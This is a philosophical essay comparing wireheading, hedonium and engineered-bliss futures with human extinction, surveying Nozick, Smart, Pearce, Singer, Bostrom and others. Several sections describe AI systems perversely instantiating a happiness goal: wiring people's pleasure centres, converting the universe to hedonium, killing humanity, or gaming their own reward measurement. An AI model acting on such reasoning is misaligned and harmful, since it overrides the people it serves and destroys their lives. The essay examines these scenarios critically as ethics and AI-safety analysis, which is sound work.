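# Engineered bliss and wireheading compared with human extinction

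## What is being compared: wireheading, engineered bliss and extinction

A bliss future is a long-lasting future in which most conscious beings live in constant, intense, engineered pleasure and do little else. Philosophers use the idea to test whether pleasure is all that makes a life good. Writers on advanced AI use it as an example of how a powerful system might go wrong, or of where people might end up by their own choice. It is worth comparing with human extinction because history would stop in both cases, but in a bliss future most conscious beings would feel wonderful.

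Suppose engineers build an AI system far more capable than any human and give it a single goal, to make people happy. The system fits everyone with electrodes that keep the brain's pleasure centres permanently active. It feeds them, protects them from disease and lets nothing interrupt the pleasure. Now suppose instead that everyone dies painlessly one night and nothing of value follows. People disagree about whether the first outcome is better than the second. Some think it is vastly better. Others think it is almost worthless, but still slightly better than extinction. Some would prefer extinction, and others think the bliss has no value, positive or negative.

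Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward systems instead of through anything the person does or perceives. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with implanted electrodes stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. AI researchers have since given it another meaning. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains that an AI agent wireheads when it manipulates the measurement of its own reward instead of getting better at the task. Such an agent may feel nothing, and its wireheading need not make anyone else feel better, so the comparison with extinction concerns only human wireheading.

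### Four states that are easy to confuse

Raw stimulation of the reward system is the simplest case. The person lies still and feels intense pleasure that is not about anything and does not change with how well things are going. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) argues that this is its great defect, because "uniformly rewarding" stimulation is inconsistent with intelligence or critical insight, which need some difference between better and worse.

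The experience machine differs from raw stimulation, though people often mention the two together. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined it in 1974 as an argument against the view that only experience matters. The device gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. They can seem to climb mountains, write a novel and fall in love. They think, remember and make plans, and may even meet setbacks if they chose to include them. The objection to the machine is that the events they experience aren't real and they are almost entirely deceived. Someone under raw stimulation need not be deceived about anything, and the objection in that case is that they do nothing.

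Under Pearce's own proposal, gradients of bliss, people would remain active in the real world. They would keep their minds, projects and varying moods, but engineers would raise the whole range of moods so that the worst day of a future life felt better than the best day of a present one. Dips in mood would still carry information, as pain and disappointment do now, and society could go on doing science and looking after itself. Pearce thinks this change would, at least intuitively, preserve most of a person's values and memories. This is hardly a bliss future in the sense above, since people would do a great deal besides feel good. The proposal is useful mainly for checking objections to bliss futures, because an objection that applies equally to gradients of bliss is an objection to great happiness itself rather than to the loss of everything else.

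Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. It notes that some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym, while others use it more broadly for matter optimised for whatever has ultimate value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described how an AI with pleasure as its only goal might make hedonium. To save resources, the system would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, which could include memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It might also simulate minds only coarsely, replace common computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of one underlying machine. The result may be a vast amount of euphoria with no people left who can remember anything or use language.

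A future could also contain more than one of these states. Pearce suggests a compromise in which utilitronium fills the reachable universe except for an island, or archipelago, of minds living on gradients of bliss. He expects little resistance from those minds, because people today, he writes, would most likely not care if some rock on the far side of the moon became utilitronium.

What a pleasure-maximising machine would bring about could depend on how its programmers defined pleasure. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) start from a neuroscientific account on which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with this definition could apply the maximum gloss to everything people sense. Or it could restructure their brains so that all the gloss went to one experience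 that takes few resources to produce, such as lying immobile on the ground. If the programmers had defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind, the machine could ignore human beings and build trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal at the maximum. Muehlhauser and Helm compare the maximum gloss on all sensations to plugging everyone into experience machines. The comparison is loose, because people with glossed sensations would still see and touch the real world, and would be delighted by all of it, even stubbing a toe. A hedonist would value the tiny minds' reward signals only if those minds felt them.

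### Imposed or chosen

The idea that an AI might force bliss on people goes back to a proposal for making AI safe. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that laws for robots would always contain loopholes and that designers should give machines emotions instead. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as the values that guide their learning, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths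 of unhappy people. He took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the scheme would fail anyway. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he objected that the goal would be satisfied by "euphoride", evidently a euphoria drug, or by quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. The drug would leave living people in bliss, whereas the mannequins would replace them, which would mean human extinction. Hibbard never accepted the argument about smiling faces, but he did accept something close to the argument about the drug. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he concedes that an AI of his design would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy.

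Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known statement of the general problem. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so a programmer who wants a machine to pursue it must define it in terms that ultimately reduce to mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers, and the definition is likely to leave something out. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system fulfils its goal as written by means its programmers would have hated. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centres would achieve the goal more fully and reliably, even though the sponsor never wanted to become "a grinning idiot". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging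 Technologies (IEET) published a commentary on the book that applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, where the goal "make us happy" leads to a permanent "bliss loop".

These scenarios predate today's language models, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that they do not fit such systems. Language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from an enormous body of human writing, so nobody has to write down a formula for happiness. That answers only part of Bostrom's worry, which was that a machine might understand what its programmers meant but have no goal of acting on that understanding. Heylighen also argues that language models have no drives of their own, though he accepts that systems exploiting badly specified rewards are a real problem. This dispute concerns how likely such an outcome is to be imposed on people, and does not affect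 how good or bad the outcome would be.

People might also choose engineered pleasure for themselves. The essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to reproduce the joy of scientific discovery and to be so much more fun than research that people would prefer them. If Stock is right, no one would have to be forced. Some forms of engineered pleasure would appeal to serious people. The page *Wirehead Hedonism* quotes the Dalai Lama telling neuroscientists in 2005 that he would be "the first patient" for an electrode that removed negative emotions, provided it carried no risk and did not harm intelligence or the critical mind. If Pearce is right about raw stimulation, it fails those conditions, and the Dalai Lama was agreeing to something much closer to gradients of bliss.

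Boredom or a sense of emptiness would not necessarily stop people from choosing engineered bliss, either. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, a review of a later book by Bostrom about life after all practical problems are solved, points out that anyone who can engineer pleasure can also engineer the feeling of meaning. The remaining objection is the suspicion that this would be cheating.

It can be hard to tell whether a change was imposed or chosen. Muehlhauser and Helm observe that a machine built to satisfy human desires might do best by rewiring everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Everyone would then sincerely consent to the change. The same difficulty would arise without a machine if parents designed their children to be contented. How an outcome comes about affects whether anyone has been wronged. Fitting people with electrodes against their will is a grave wrong by almost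 any standard, but so is killing them. To judge which outcome is better, one has to hold fixed how each comes about, or at least judge that separately.

### What makes a life go well, and how lives add up

Three theories of well-being dominate the debate. One is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. On this view, two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good, even if their circumstances differ.

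According to objective list theories, goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better whether or not they please the person who has them. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so a defender of such a theory can think that people in permanent bliss have one real good but are worse off for lacking the others.

According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Applying the theory to bliss futures also requires deciding which desires count. A woman might want to finish a book and raise a daughter until a machine rewires her to want only her present sensation. She is then doing badly by her old desires but perfectly by her new ones.

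In ordinary life these theories seldom disagree about what to do. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) point out that money, education and health benefit people according to all of the theories, and that the things people want mostly make them feel better too. They call this agreement a contingent fact about the present world. A civilisation able to design its own members could produce beings with endless pleasure and no friendships, or with every wish granted and hardly any pleasure. They give the example of a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. That future may have lost almost everything an objective list theorist values, whereas a hedonist would think it a serious mistake to fill the future with rich, striving human lives when the same resources could have supported happiness machines.

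A theory of well-being covers one life at a time, and to compare whole futures one also needs a way of combining lives. The simplest is the total view: an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being in it, so that adding happy lives makes it better. In symbols, if *v*ᵢ is the well-being of individual *i*, the value of the outcome is

V = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which builds a more elaborate theory on this sum, assigns well-being of 0 to anyone who does not exist in the outcome. An empty world therefore totals zero. Ten billion people with well-being of 100 each total a trillion, and twice as many such people total two trillion. The total view does not specify what well-being consists of. Among people who accept it, a hedonist will assign a very large value to a galaxy of hedonium, while an objective list theorist may assign a small one because they judge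 each life in it to be poor.

### Extinction as the zero point

Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They give this outcome a value of 0 and give a value of 1 to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future with a value above 0.9 a eutopia.

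Setting extinction at zero is a convention, like the zero on the Celsius scale. Extinction would still be a loss, because it forfeits everything between 0 and 1 on this scale. A negative number means only that a future is worse than extinction, and such a future need not contain any suffering.

The numbers in between come from comparing gambles with certain outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill count eutopia as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. If V(E) is the value of eutopia, V(B) is the value of a bliss future and extinction is worth 0, then the gamble is worth ½V(E). Preferring the gamble to the bliss future means that ½V(E) is greater than V(B), so V(E) is more than twice V(B).

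Varying the odds gives a finer measure. V(B) is the probability *p* at which a *p* chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as B for certain. Someone who would give up guaranteed bliss for humanity only if the chance of the best future were at least 90 per cent values the bliss at 0.9. If they would accept a chance as low as one in a thousand, they value it at 0.001.

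If B is worse than extinction, no such probability exists, because even certain extinction would be an improvement. B's value then has to be found from the probability *q* at which certain extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a *q* chance of the best future and B otherwise. Setting *q* + (1 − *q*)V(B) equal to 0, the value of extinction, gives V(B) = −*q*/(1 − *q*). For someone who finds extinction exactly as good as an even gamble, B has a value of −1, as far below extinction as the best future is above it. For someone who would take the gamble with as little as a 1 per cent chance of the best future, B has a value of about −0.01, barely below extinction.

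The method requires that any two prospects be comparable and that preferences among gambles be consistent in certain ways. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some moral views do not meet these conditions. Such views may be unable to compare bliss with extinction.

Even where the method works, its results are easy to misread. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that very few futures come near the best, then a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than the guarantee of any one of many futures that would be, in their words, "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". So a future can score low and still be very good, because it is scored against a far better one.

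Their definition of extinction also affects how hedonium is classified. If an AI killed every human being and converted the Earth into hedonium, humanity would be biologically extinct. Under their definition, however, the outcome counts as extinction and scores 0 unless the hedonium is a morally valuable successor. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could therefore agree on every physical fact, including the amount of euphoria, and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct. To avoid settling the comparison by definition, it helps to treat the zero as a future with no people and no sentient successors of any kind, and then ask whether hedonium is better than that.

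### Three things that "worse than death" can mean

People who recoil from permanent bliss often call it a fate worse than death. They may mean that it is worse for the individual than dying. Whether the rest of her life in bliss would be better for her than no further life depends on the theory of well-being and on whether she survives the process. If the process destroys her and leaves a blissful stranger in her body, it is no better for her than death.

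Or they may mean that a world of bliss is worse than an empty world. The two questions can have different answers. In the case of the blissful stranger, the change is no better for the woman than dying, but the world afterwards contains a great deal of pleasure and may be better than an empty one. Someone could also hold that each wireheaded person is better off than dead, but that the permanent degradation of humanity is so bad in itself that an empty world would be better.

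Often, though, people have in mind the good future that humanity could have had instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that various religious, environmentalist and socialist outlooks find the present world deeply flawed, with much of its potential value lost, but stress that this does not mean these outlooks rank it below extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), writing about futures that contain suffering on a vast scale, likewise separate outcomes more severe than extinction from less severe ones that many people would want to avoid, though not as urgently as extinction. The same distinction is needed for a bliss future, even though such a future contains no suffering by design.

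The term "existential catastrophe" can obscure the difference between engineered bliss and extinction because it can cover both. *Beyond Existential Risk* applies it to a future of near-zero value in which a misaligned AI takes control but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Keeping humanity in permanent bliss could also count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone were alive. If that future scored 0.001, humanity would have lost 99.9 per cent of what it might have had, but the outcome would still be better than extinction.

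## The view that a future of pure bliss is far better than extinction

A hedonist would reject a score of 0.001 for a humanity living in permanent bliss. If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, people who feel intense pleasure all the time have what matters, and any science, art or friendship they gave up was valuable only for the enjoyment it brought. On this view, extinction is far worse because it would take away the enjoyment too. The same reasoning implies that the best future may have no people in it.

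### The argument in four premises

The hedonist's case rests on these claims:

1. Pleasure is good in itself for whoever feels it.
2. Nothing else is good in itself.
3. More pleasure is better than less, whoever feels it and whenever they feel it.
4. An empty world contains no pleasure.

Something is intrinsically good if it has value apart from what it leads to. Cake is not intrinsically good because, as *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* explains, its goodness depends on the pleasure it causes in people's taste buds. Hedonists think knowledge and freedom are good in much the same way, because of the pleasure they lead to.

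Nobody needs all four premises to prefer bliss to extinction. The first and the fourth are enough, so long as the bliss future contains nothing bad enough to cancel the pleasure. With the third premise, bliss becomes far better than extinction, because an engineered future could hold billions of blissful lives and go on for billions of years. (Some philosophers deny that repeated pleasures add up in this way.)

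The second premise makes hedonium the best use of matter. Suppose a kilogram of matter produces *h* units of pleasure per second as part of a flourishing human society and *k* units as hedonium. Hedonium is by definition the most efficient arrangement, so *k* is greater than *h*. Using *M* kilograms for people instead of hedonium therefore produces *M*(*k* − *h*) fewer units of pleasure per second. Only a good other than pleasure could make up the difference, and according to the second premise there is none.

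The philosophers Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have defended that premise at length. They are hedonistic utilitarians, so they think the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), they follow the method of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who asked his readers to reflect on what is ultimately desirable. They believe that only conscious experience is. In their view, any pleasure a pig or an insect feels has intrinsic value, but the animal's existence would have none if it felt nothing.

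They also take from Sidgwick a definition of pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings, when they have it, at least implicitly apprehend as desirable. They stress that unintelligent beings can feel pleasure too. Similarly, a mushroom that would make people ill is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. So on this definition, hedonium could feel pleasure even if it lacked the intelligence to apprehend anything.

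Most people have a strong intuition that things other than pleasure matter too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek distrust such intuitions, because natural selection would have made people care about themselves, their relatives and their allies whether or not those concerns were justified. Impartial concern for strangers has no such explanation, and they think people are more likely to have reached it by reasoning. They call this argument persuasive but not decisive. It also supports impartiality better than hedonism, since natural selection would have made animals prize pleasure too, as a guide to food and sex. A hedonist has to add that people know more directly that pleasure is good, by feeling it.

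Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that they have not finished explaining what pleasure is and that two problems need more work. If pleasure is one particular kind of feeling, as sweetness is one kind of taste, they need to say why that feeling would be good for someone who did not want it. If pleasure is instead any feeling that people want for its own sake, its value begins to look like the value of getting what one wants.

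### Smart's electrode operator

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart (1973), himself a utilitarian, asked whether a utilitarian should welcome a society of wireheads. He had read about the rats with electrodes in their brains, and he pictured "the voluptuary of the future" as a bald man with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Automatic factories would leave this man only a few hours' work a week, and he would spend the rest of his time at a switch. Smart asked whether all our ethical planning should lead to this, and answered "Surely not". He could not help feeling that people were made for higher things, although he knew that they had evolved and were not made for anything.

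Hedonists usually explain such feelings by pointing to consequences. They say poetry is better than a trivial game because it sharpens the mind and leads to further pleasures, a property that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham called fecundity. Electrodes might be very bad in this respect, since people might lose interest in everything else and the human race might die out. Gómez-Emilsson (2016) is sympathetic to wireheading, but in *Wireheading Done Right* he has a similar worry that its crude forms might lead people to stop feeding their children or paying their taxes.

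Smart therefore changed the example so that the operator does a full share of work, comes home to a few hours at the switch and suffers no ill effects. Eventually, medicine, farming and engineering become so good that nobody is hungry or ill and most people can spend most of their time at the switch. Smart asked whether this would be a satisfactory state of society and answered, "Surely the pure hedonist would have to say that it was."

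He then wondered whether the operator was really happy. He had no doubt that the man would be contented and enjoying himself, but he thought that calling someone happy also partly expresses a favourable attitude to their condition and contentment at the prospect of being in it oneself. People who want to write a book or get into a cricket team are not contented at the prospect of becoming electrode operators, even if they know that they would be perfectly contented afterwards. They dread something that they know they will like. Smart compared this with the opposite case, a ride in a cable car. When he bought the ticket, he knew that he would soon be hanging over a chasm and wishing he had stayed on the ground, yet he would have been annoyed if they had refused to sell him one.

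This explains why people hesitate over the word, but it is not a reason to think the operator's life is bad, and Smart did not present it as one. He thought that many of his readers, like the philosopher John Stuart Mill, had a basic preference for complex and intellectual pleasures, and that others, like Bentham, did not. He called this "simply an ultimate difference in attitude".

Smart's distinction between pleasure and contentment is more useful for the comparison with extinction. Contentment is roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires. A stone has no unsatisfied desires, so complete unconsciousness is the extreme case of contentment. If people in a bliss future had only contentment, they would be no better off in this respect than if they were dead. A hedonist who thinks bliss is better than extinction therefore needs pleasure to be something positive, as Smart thought it was.

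Smart also imagined a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others exist and are being tortured, and is delighted by the thought. G. E. Moore had held that some pleasures are bad in themselves, and this one is a good candidate, but Smart judged this universe better than one with no sentient beings, because the sadist is happy and has no one to harm. He attributed people's revulsion to conditioning. Sadists in the real world nearly always do harm, so people come to find sadistic pleasure itself repugnant, much as someone who got an electric shock with every taste of cheese would come to find cheese disgusting. Anyone who agrees with Smart about the sadist should find it easy to prefer a universe of harmless wireheads to an empty one, even if they share his reluctance to call the wireheads happy.

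### Pearce on hedonium

Pearce takes the hedonist's conclusion further than Smart did. He observes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of who they are during it. Judging by their behavior, most men in particular find it too brief and too infrequent. He asks whether anyone would or should want such pleasure to stop if it were available indefinitely and many times more intense than the best human orgasm, and hedonium would presumably feel even better than that.

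The observation is good evidence that constant bliss would not feel unpleasant, but weaker evidence that people would be right to want it for ever. Someone who wishes an orgasm lasted longer wants a few more minutes of it, in a life that has other things in it, and a person overwhelmed by pleasure is in a poor position to notice what they are missing. Pearce himself suggests that hedonium does not appeal to most people partly because they expect to lose themselves in it.

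David Pearce thinks classical (hedonistic) utilitarianism has consequences that few of its supporters have noticed. Once the technology exists, they would have a duty to launch self-copying probes at close to the speed of light and convert the galaxy into hedonium, then other galaxies as far as physics allows. He calls this a utilitronium shockwave. Classical utilitarians cannot dismiss this duty as centuries or millennia away, since their theory counts later pleasures as much as earlier ones. Pearce does not accept the duty himself because he is a negative utilitarian, who thinks that only preventing suffering ultimately matters.

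He thinks even strict classical utilitarians should work for gradients of bliss for the foreseeable future, partly because someone has to look after the world. Constant orgasm is not about anything in the world, so selection would tend to weed out creatures disposed to it, whereas minds whose happiness varies with events could maintain themselves and their surroundings indefinitely. He also thinks constitutionally happy people would be unable even to imagine using a doomsday weapon. He says the prospect of hedonium motivates only a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" drawn to its simplicity and elegance.

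All of these reasons are practical. If machines could one day maintain the hedonium and public opinion no longer mattered, a strict hedonist would no longer need gradients of bliss. Pearce's compromise, with hedonium everywhere outside the region where people live, is also practical. He calls it theoretically inelegant but effective. A strict hedonist could accept it but would still consider the matter in the inhabited region wasted.

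### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom reached almost the same compromise in *Superintelligence*. He considered a proposal to build an AI that would do whatever is morally right, and asked what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. The AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Running a human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". Bostrom was reluctant to accept this and suggested setting aside a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could build civilisations lasting billions of years. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium. He said he was inclined to prefer this, and that doing so was consistent with placing great weight on morality.

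The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that it was nothing of the kind. Let *H* be the pleasure that one galaxy yields as hedonium, *W* the well-being of the civilisations in the preserve, and *N* the number of other galaxies. Then

all hedonium = *NH* + *H*

hedonium with a preserve = *NH* + *W*

If *N* is a hundred billion, the preserve reduces the total value of an all-hedonium universe by at most about one part in a hundred billion. But the absolute loss is *H* − *W*, however many other galaxies there are. In Häggström's example, 10²⁴ beings thrive in the preserve where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have existed. By the hedonist's standards, choosing the preserve would then be far worse than every other immoral act in history. Häggström compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are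 still alive.

Singer's view supports Häggström's arithmetic. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asks whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if the universe contained many intelligent aliens whom we could never reach. Singer answers that the loss would be the same, because the same amount of happiness would be lost. However, Häggström likes the idea of the preserve, as Bostrom does, and admits that he does not know what he would do. He claims only that a person who chooses the preserve has put something else ahead of hedonistic morality.

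An AI acting on hedonistic utilitarianism might choose extinction instead of bliss. Häggström imagines it discovering that every possible sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The highest achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate everyone. The case for a bliss future therefore depends on engineers being able to make beings whose pleasure outweighs their pain.

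Häggström (2021) later argued in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI nobody had programmed to act this way would do so only if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold. If they do, and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, building a superintelligent AI would doom humanity. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but an AI would not automatically follow it, the designers would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

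### Killing everyone and replacing them

Many people conclude from this that something is wrong with the premises. Simon Knutsson (2017) has developed the objection most fully. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every sentient being on the planet and replace them with new ones, perhaps sentient machines or brains in vats, so that the future contains more total well-being. Utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right, even if the gain is slight. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims already live in a world without suffering, and utilitarianism still implies that killing and replacing them would be right. In an interview in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce similarly objects that classical utilitarianism would oblige a superintelligence to obliterate even a blissful civilisation with a utilitronium shockwave.

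Knutsson is drawn to negative utilitarianism and aims to defend it by comparing it with ordinary utilitarianism. Critics of the negative view have long used what he calls the world destruction argument, which says that someone who cares only about reducing suffering should kill everyone painlessly if they can. One critic, Smart (1989), objected in *Negative utilitarianism* that the theory would favour a "benevolent world exploder". Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarians face an objection at least as strong. Smart had come close to stating this objection in 1973. He wrote that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, people should use contraception to shrink the human population until just enough humans remain to guard millions of placid sheep. He found this hard to accept but did not think it could ever become a practical question.

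The objection does not count against the narrower claim that bliss is better than extinction. If everyone were about to die anyway and the only choice left were between hedonium and an empty universe, nobody would be killed to make the hedonium. The objection applies when people could otherwise go on living. Hedonists then have to explain why killing them would be wrong, or admit that it would not be.

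A hedonist about value could hold that the hedonium universe would be better but that nobody may kill to bring it about, because people have a right to life that no amount of pleasure can override. Smart drew a similar distinction between judging outcomes and judging acts, noting that a non-utilitarian might agree that an act has better consequences and still call it unjust. This answer requires giving up utilitarianism, and it solves only part of the problem. Suppose that people freely decide to have no more children, live out their lives in comfort and leave behind machines that will make hedonium. They have violated no one's rights, but the hedonist must still say that the universe is better with hedonium in their place. People who think that conclusion is wrong are rejecting the second premise, and a right to life gives them no grounds for doing so.

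Another reply limits whose pleasure counts. Singer describes the choice in a chapter on killing animals in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011). The total view counts the pleasure of beings who would not otherwise exist, whereas the "prior existence" view counts only beings whose existence is already a given. For a hedonist who holds the prior existence view, the pleasure of new beings is no reason to create them, so it is no reason to kill people and replace them, or to prefer hedonium to an empty universe. This hedonist avoids the objection by giving up the case for hedonium, but still has reason to think that wireheading living people into permanent bliss would be better than letting them die.

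Many utilitarians appeal instead to uncertainty. Singer says that people who cannot be sure of their calculations should often follow ordinary rules. Knutsson accepts that there are strong practical reasons to compromise with others, and that an AI meant to create vast happiness might create vast suffering by mistake. Pearce argues that digital computers can never be conscious. If he is right, an AI that killed everyone to run blissful simulations would cause extinction without creating any bliss.

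Uncertainty of this kind is a good reason not to try it now, but it is a weak answer to the objection because the stakes are so large. On Häggström's figures, a strict hedonist should gamble a galaxy of thriving people on any chance of hedonium better than about one in a billion trillion, provided that the worst result of failure was an empty galaxy. At better odds, only the risk of an outcome worse than an empty galaxy, or doubt about hedonism itself, could make the hedonist hold back. Saying that good people would be firmly disposed against killing does not help much either. Knutsson points out that the killing would still be right by the utilitarian's own standard, and that a utilitarian facing such high stakes should calculate rather than rely on habit.

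The remaining option is to accept the result. In the 2023 interview, Cowen presents a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which aliens who would be happier on Earth than we are come to eliminate us. Cowen doubts that any utilitarian would fight on their side. Singer replies, "Okay, you've just met one." He first assumes that the aliens are wise and give full weight to human interests. When Cowen objects that they may only be happier, not wise, Singer still takes their side because he claims no loyalty to his species over the general good. A commenter in the 2019 thread *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?* defends the same conclusion on the grounds that only experience matters and personal identity does not. The commenter asks why it would be bad if someone vaporised you in your sleep and a perfect copy appeared a millisecond later.

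Accepting this result is consistent, but its defenders often make it sound more attractive than their premises justify. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who pictures a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot and urges humanity to step down for beings wiser, more peaceful and more inventive than itself. Hedonium need not be wise or inventive, and a hedonist cannot count the absence of these qualities as a loss. It would also have no one's memories or plans, unlike the commenter's perfect copy, which would have yours.

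Knutsson also asks which kinds of killing people find easiest to justify. His examples are putting down a badly injured animal, shooting someone who is about to commit murder, and fighting a war to prevent worse violence. In each case the killing prevents something terrible. In Suboptimal Paradise nobody is suffering or in danger, and the only gain from killing would be the extra pleasure of beings who do not yet exist.

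## The view that it would lose almost everything of value

Most opponents of the case for hedonium reject its second premise, that nothing except pleasure is good in itself. They can agree that people in permanent bliss would feel wonderful and that this is good. But they think such people would lack most of what makes a life worth having, so a future full of them would contain only a small part of the value humanity could have had. To establish this, they need to show both that other things matter and that pleasure is worth little without them. They have good arguments for the first claim, but the second is much harder to show.

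### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, who asked readers whether they would plug into his device for life. He tried to remove the practical reasons for saying no. Customers choose from a large library of experiences, and every two years they leave the tank for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years' worth. While inside, they believe it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after other people. He expected readers to refuse anyway. His argument goes roughly as follows:

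1. If nothing mattered to us except how our lives feel from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that made them feel as good as possible.
2. We do have a reason to refuse, as we discover when we imagine the choice and find that we would not plug in.
3. So something matters to us besides how our lives feel.

A hedonist will attack the second premise. People may refuse out of fear or habit, and experiments suggest that attachment to the life they already have explains some of their reluctance. Nozick therefore needed to say what the good reasons were. He thought that we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. Often we want the experience only because we first want to do the thing. He also objected that the machine would confine us to a man-made world, "no deeper or more important than that which people can construct", when many people want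 to stay open to contact with something deeper. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality. (He also thought that we want to be a certain sort of person, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide".)

Nozick also imagined two machines that might seem to answer these objections. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves. He was sure that people would not use the transformation machine and then plug into the experience machine. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, which no machine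 can do for us.

He returned to the subject in 1989 with an example that needs no technology. Parents would not want their children to have very satisfying lives in which critics secretly sneered at their work, their partners were unfaithful and their own children detested them, even if they never found out. In his view, people desire a connection with reality because it is important, and it would be important even if they did not desire it. He therefore denied that the machine's fault was failing to give people what they desire. Engineers could not solve the problem by removing the desire, because someone who had stopped caring about the real world would be just as cut off from it.

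A bliss future would usually offer people even less than the experience machine, because under raw stimulation they would not seem to themselves to be doing anything. Nozick also discussed such a life, one of "mindless pleasures or bovine contentment", and thought that people would give up some happiness for more depth.

He did not show how much happiness they should give up. He thought most people would choose a life that gets steadily happier over one that gets steadily less happy, even if the declining life contained slightly more happiness in total. But he added that the choice might be different if the declining life contained vastly more, as engineered bliss would. When he asked whether happiness might still be most of what matters, he called it "only a small part of the interesting story" because it played a small role in his own reflections. This is a poor way to measure its importance,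 because philosophers think most about what is difficult or disputed, and few people dispute that happiness is good, including him, since he called it "undeniably wonderful".

Nozick also specified that he was asking whether life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than something dire, such as a life of torture. A person can consistently refuse the machine when the alternative is an ordinary life and accept it when the alternative is death.

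### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky came to a similar view by thinking about the pills Greg Stock described, which would give people the joy of scientific discovery. He told Stock that the pills might well be more fun than real research, and that he would therefore make sure never to take them. Each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

He explains his refusal in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. People tend to do what makes them happy, but happiness need not be their only reason for doing it. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he values the relief both for its own sake and because it lets him go on writing. Showing that all value comes down to happiness would require showing that happiness is the only consequence that counts in every decision, not just the most important one.

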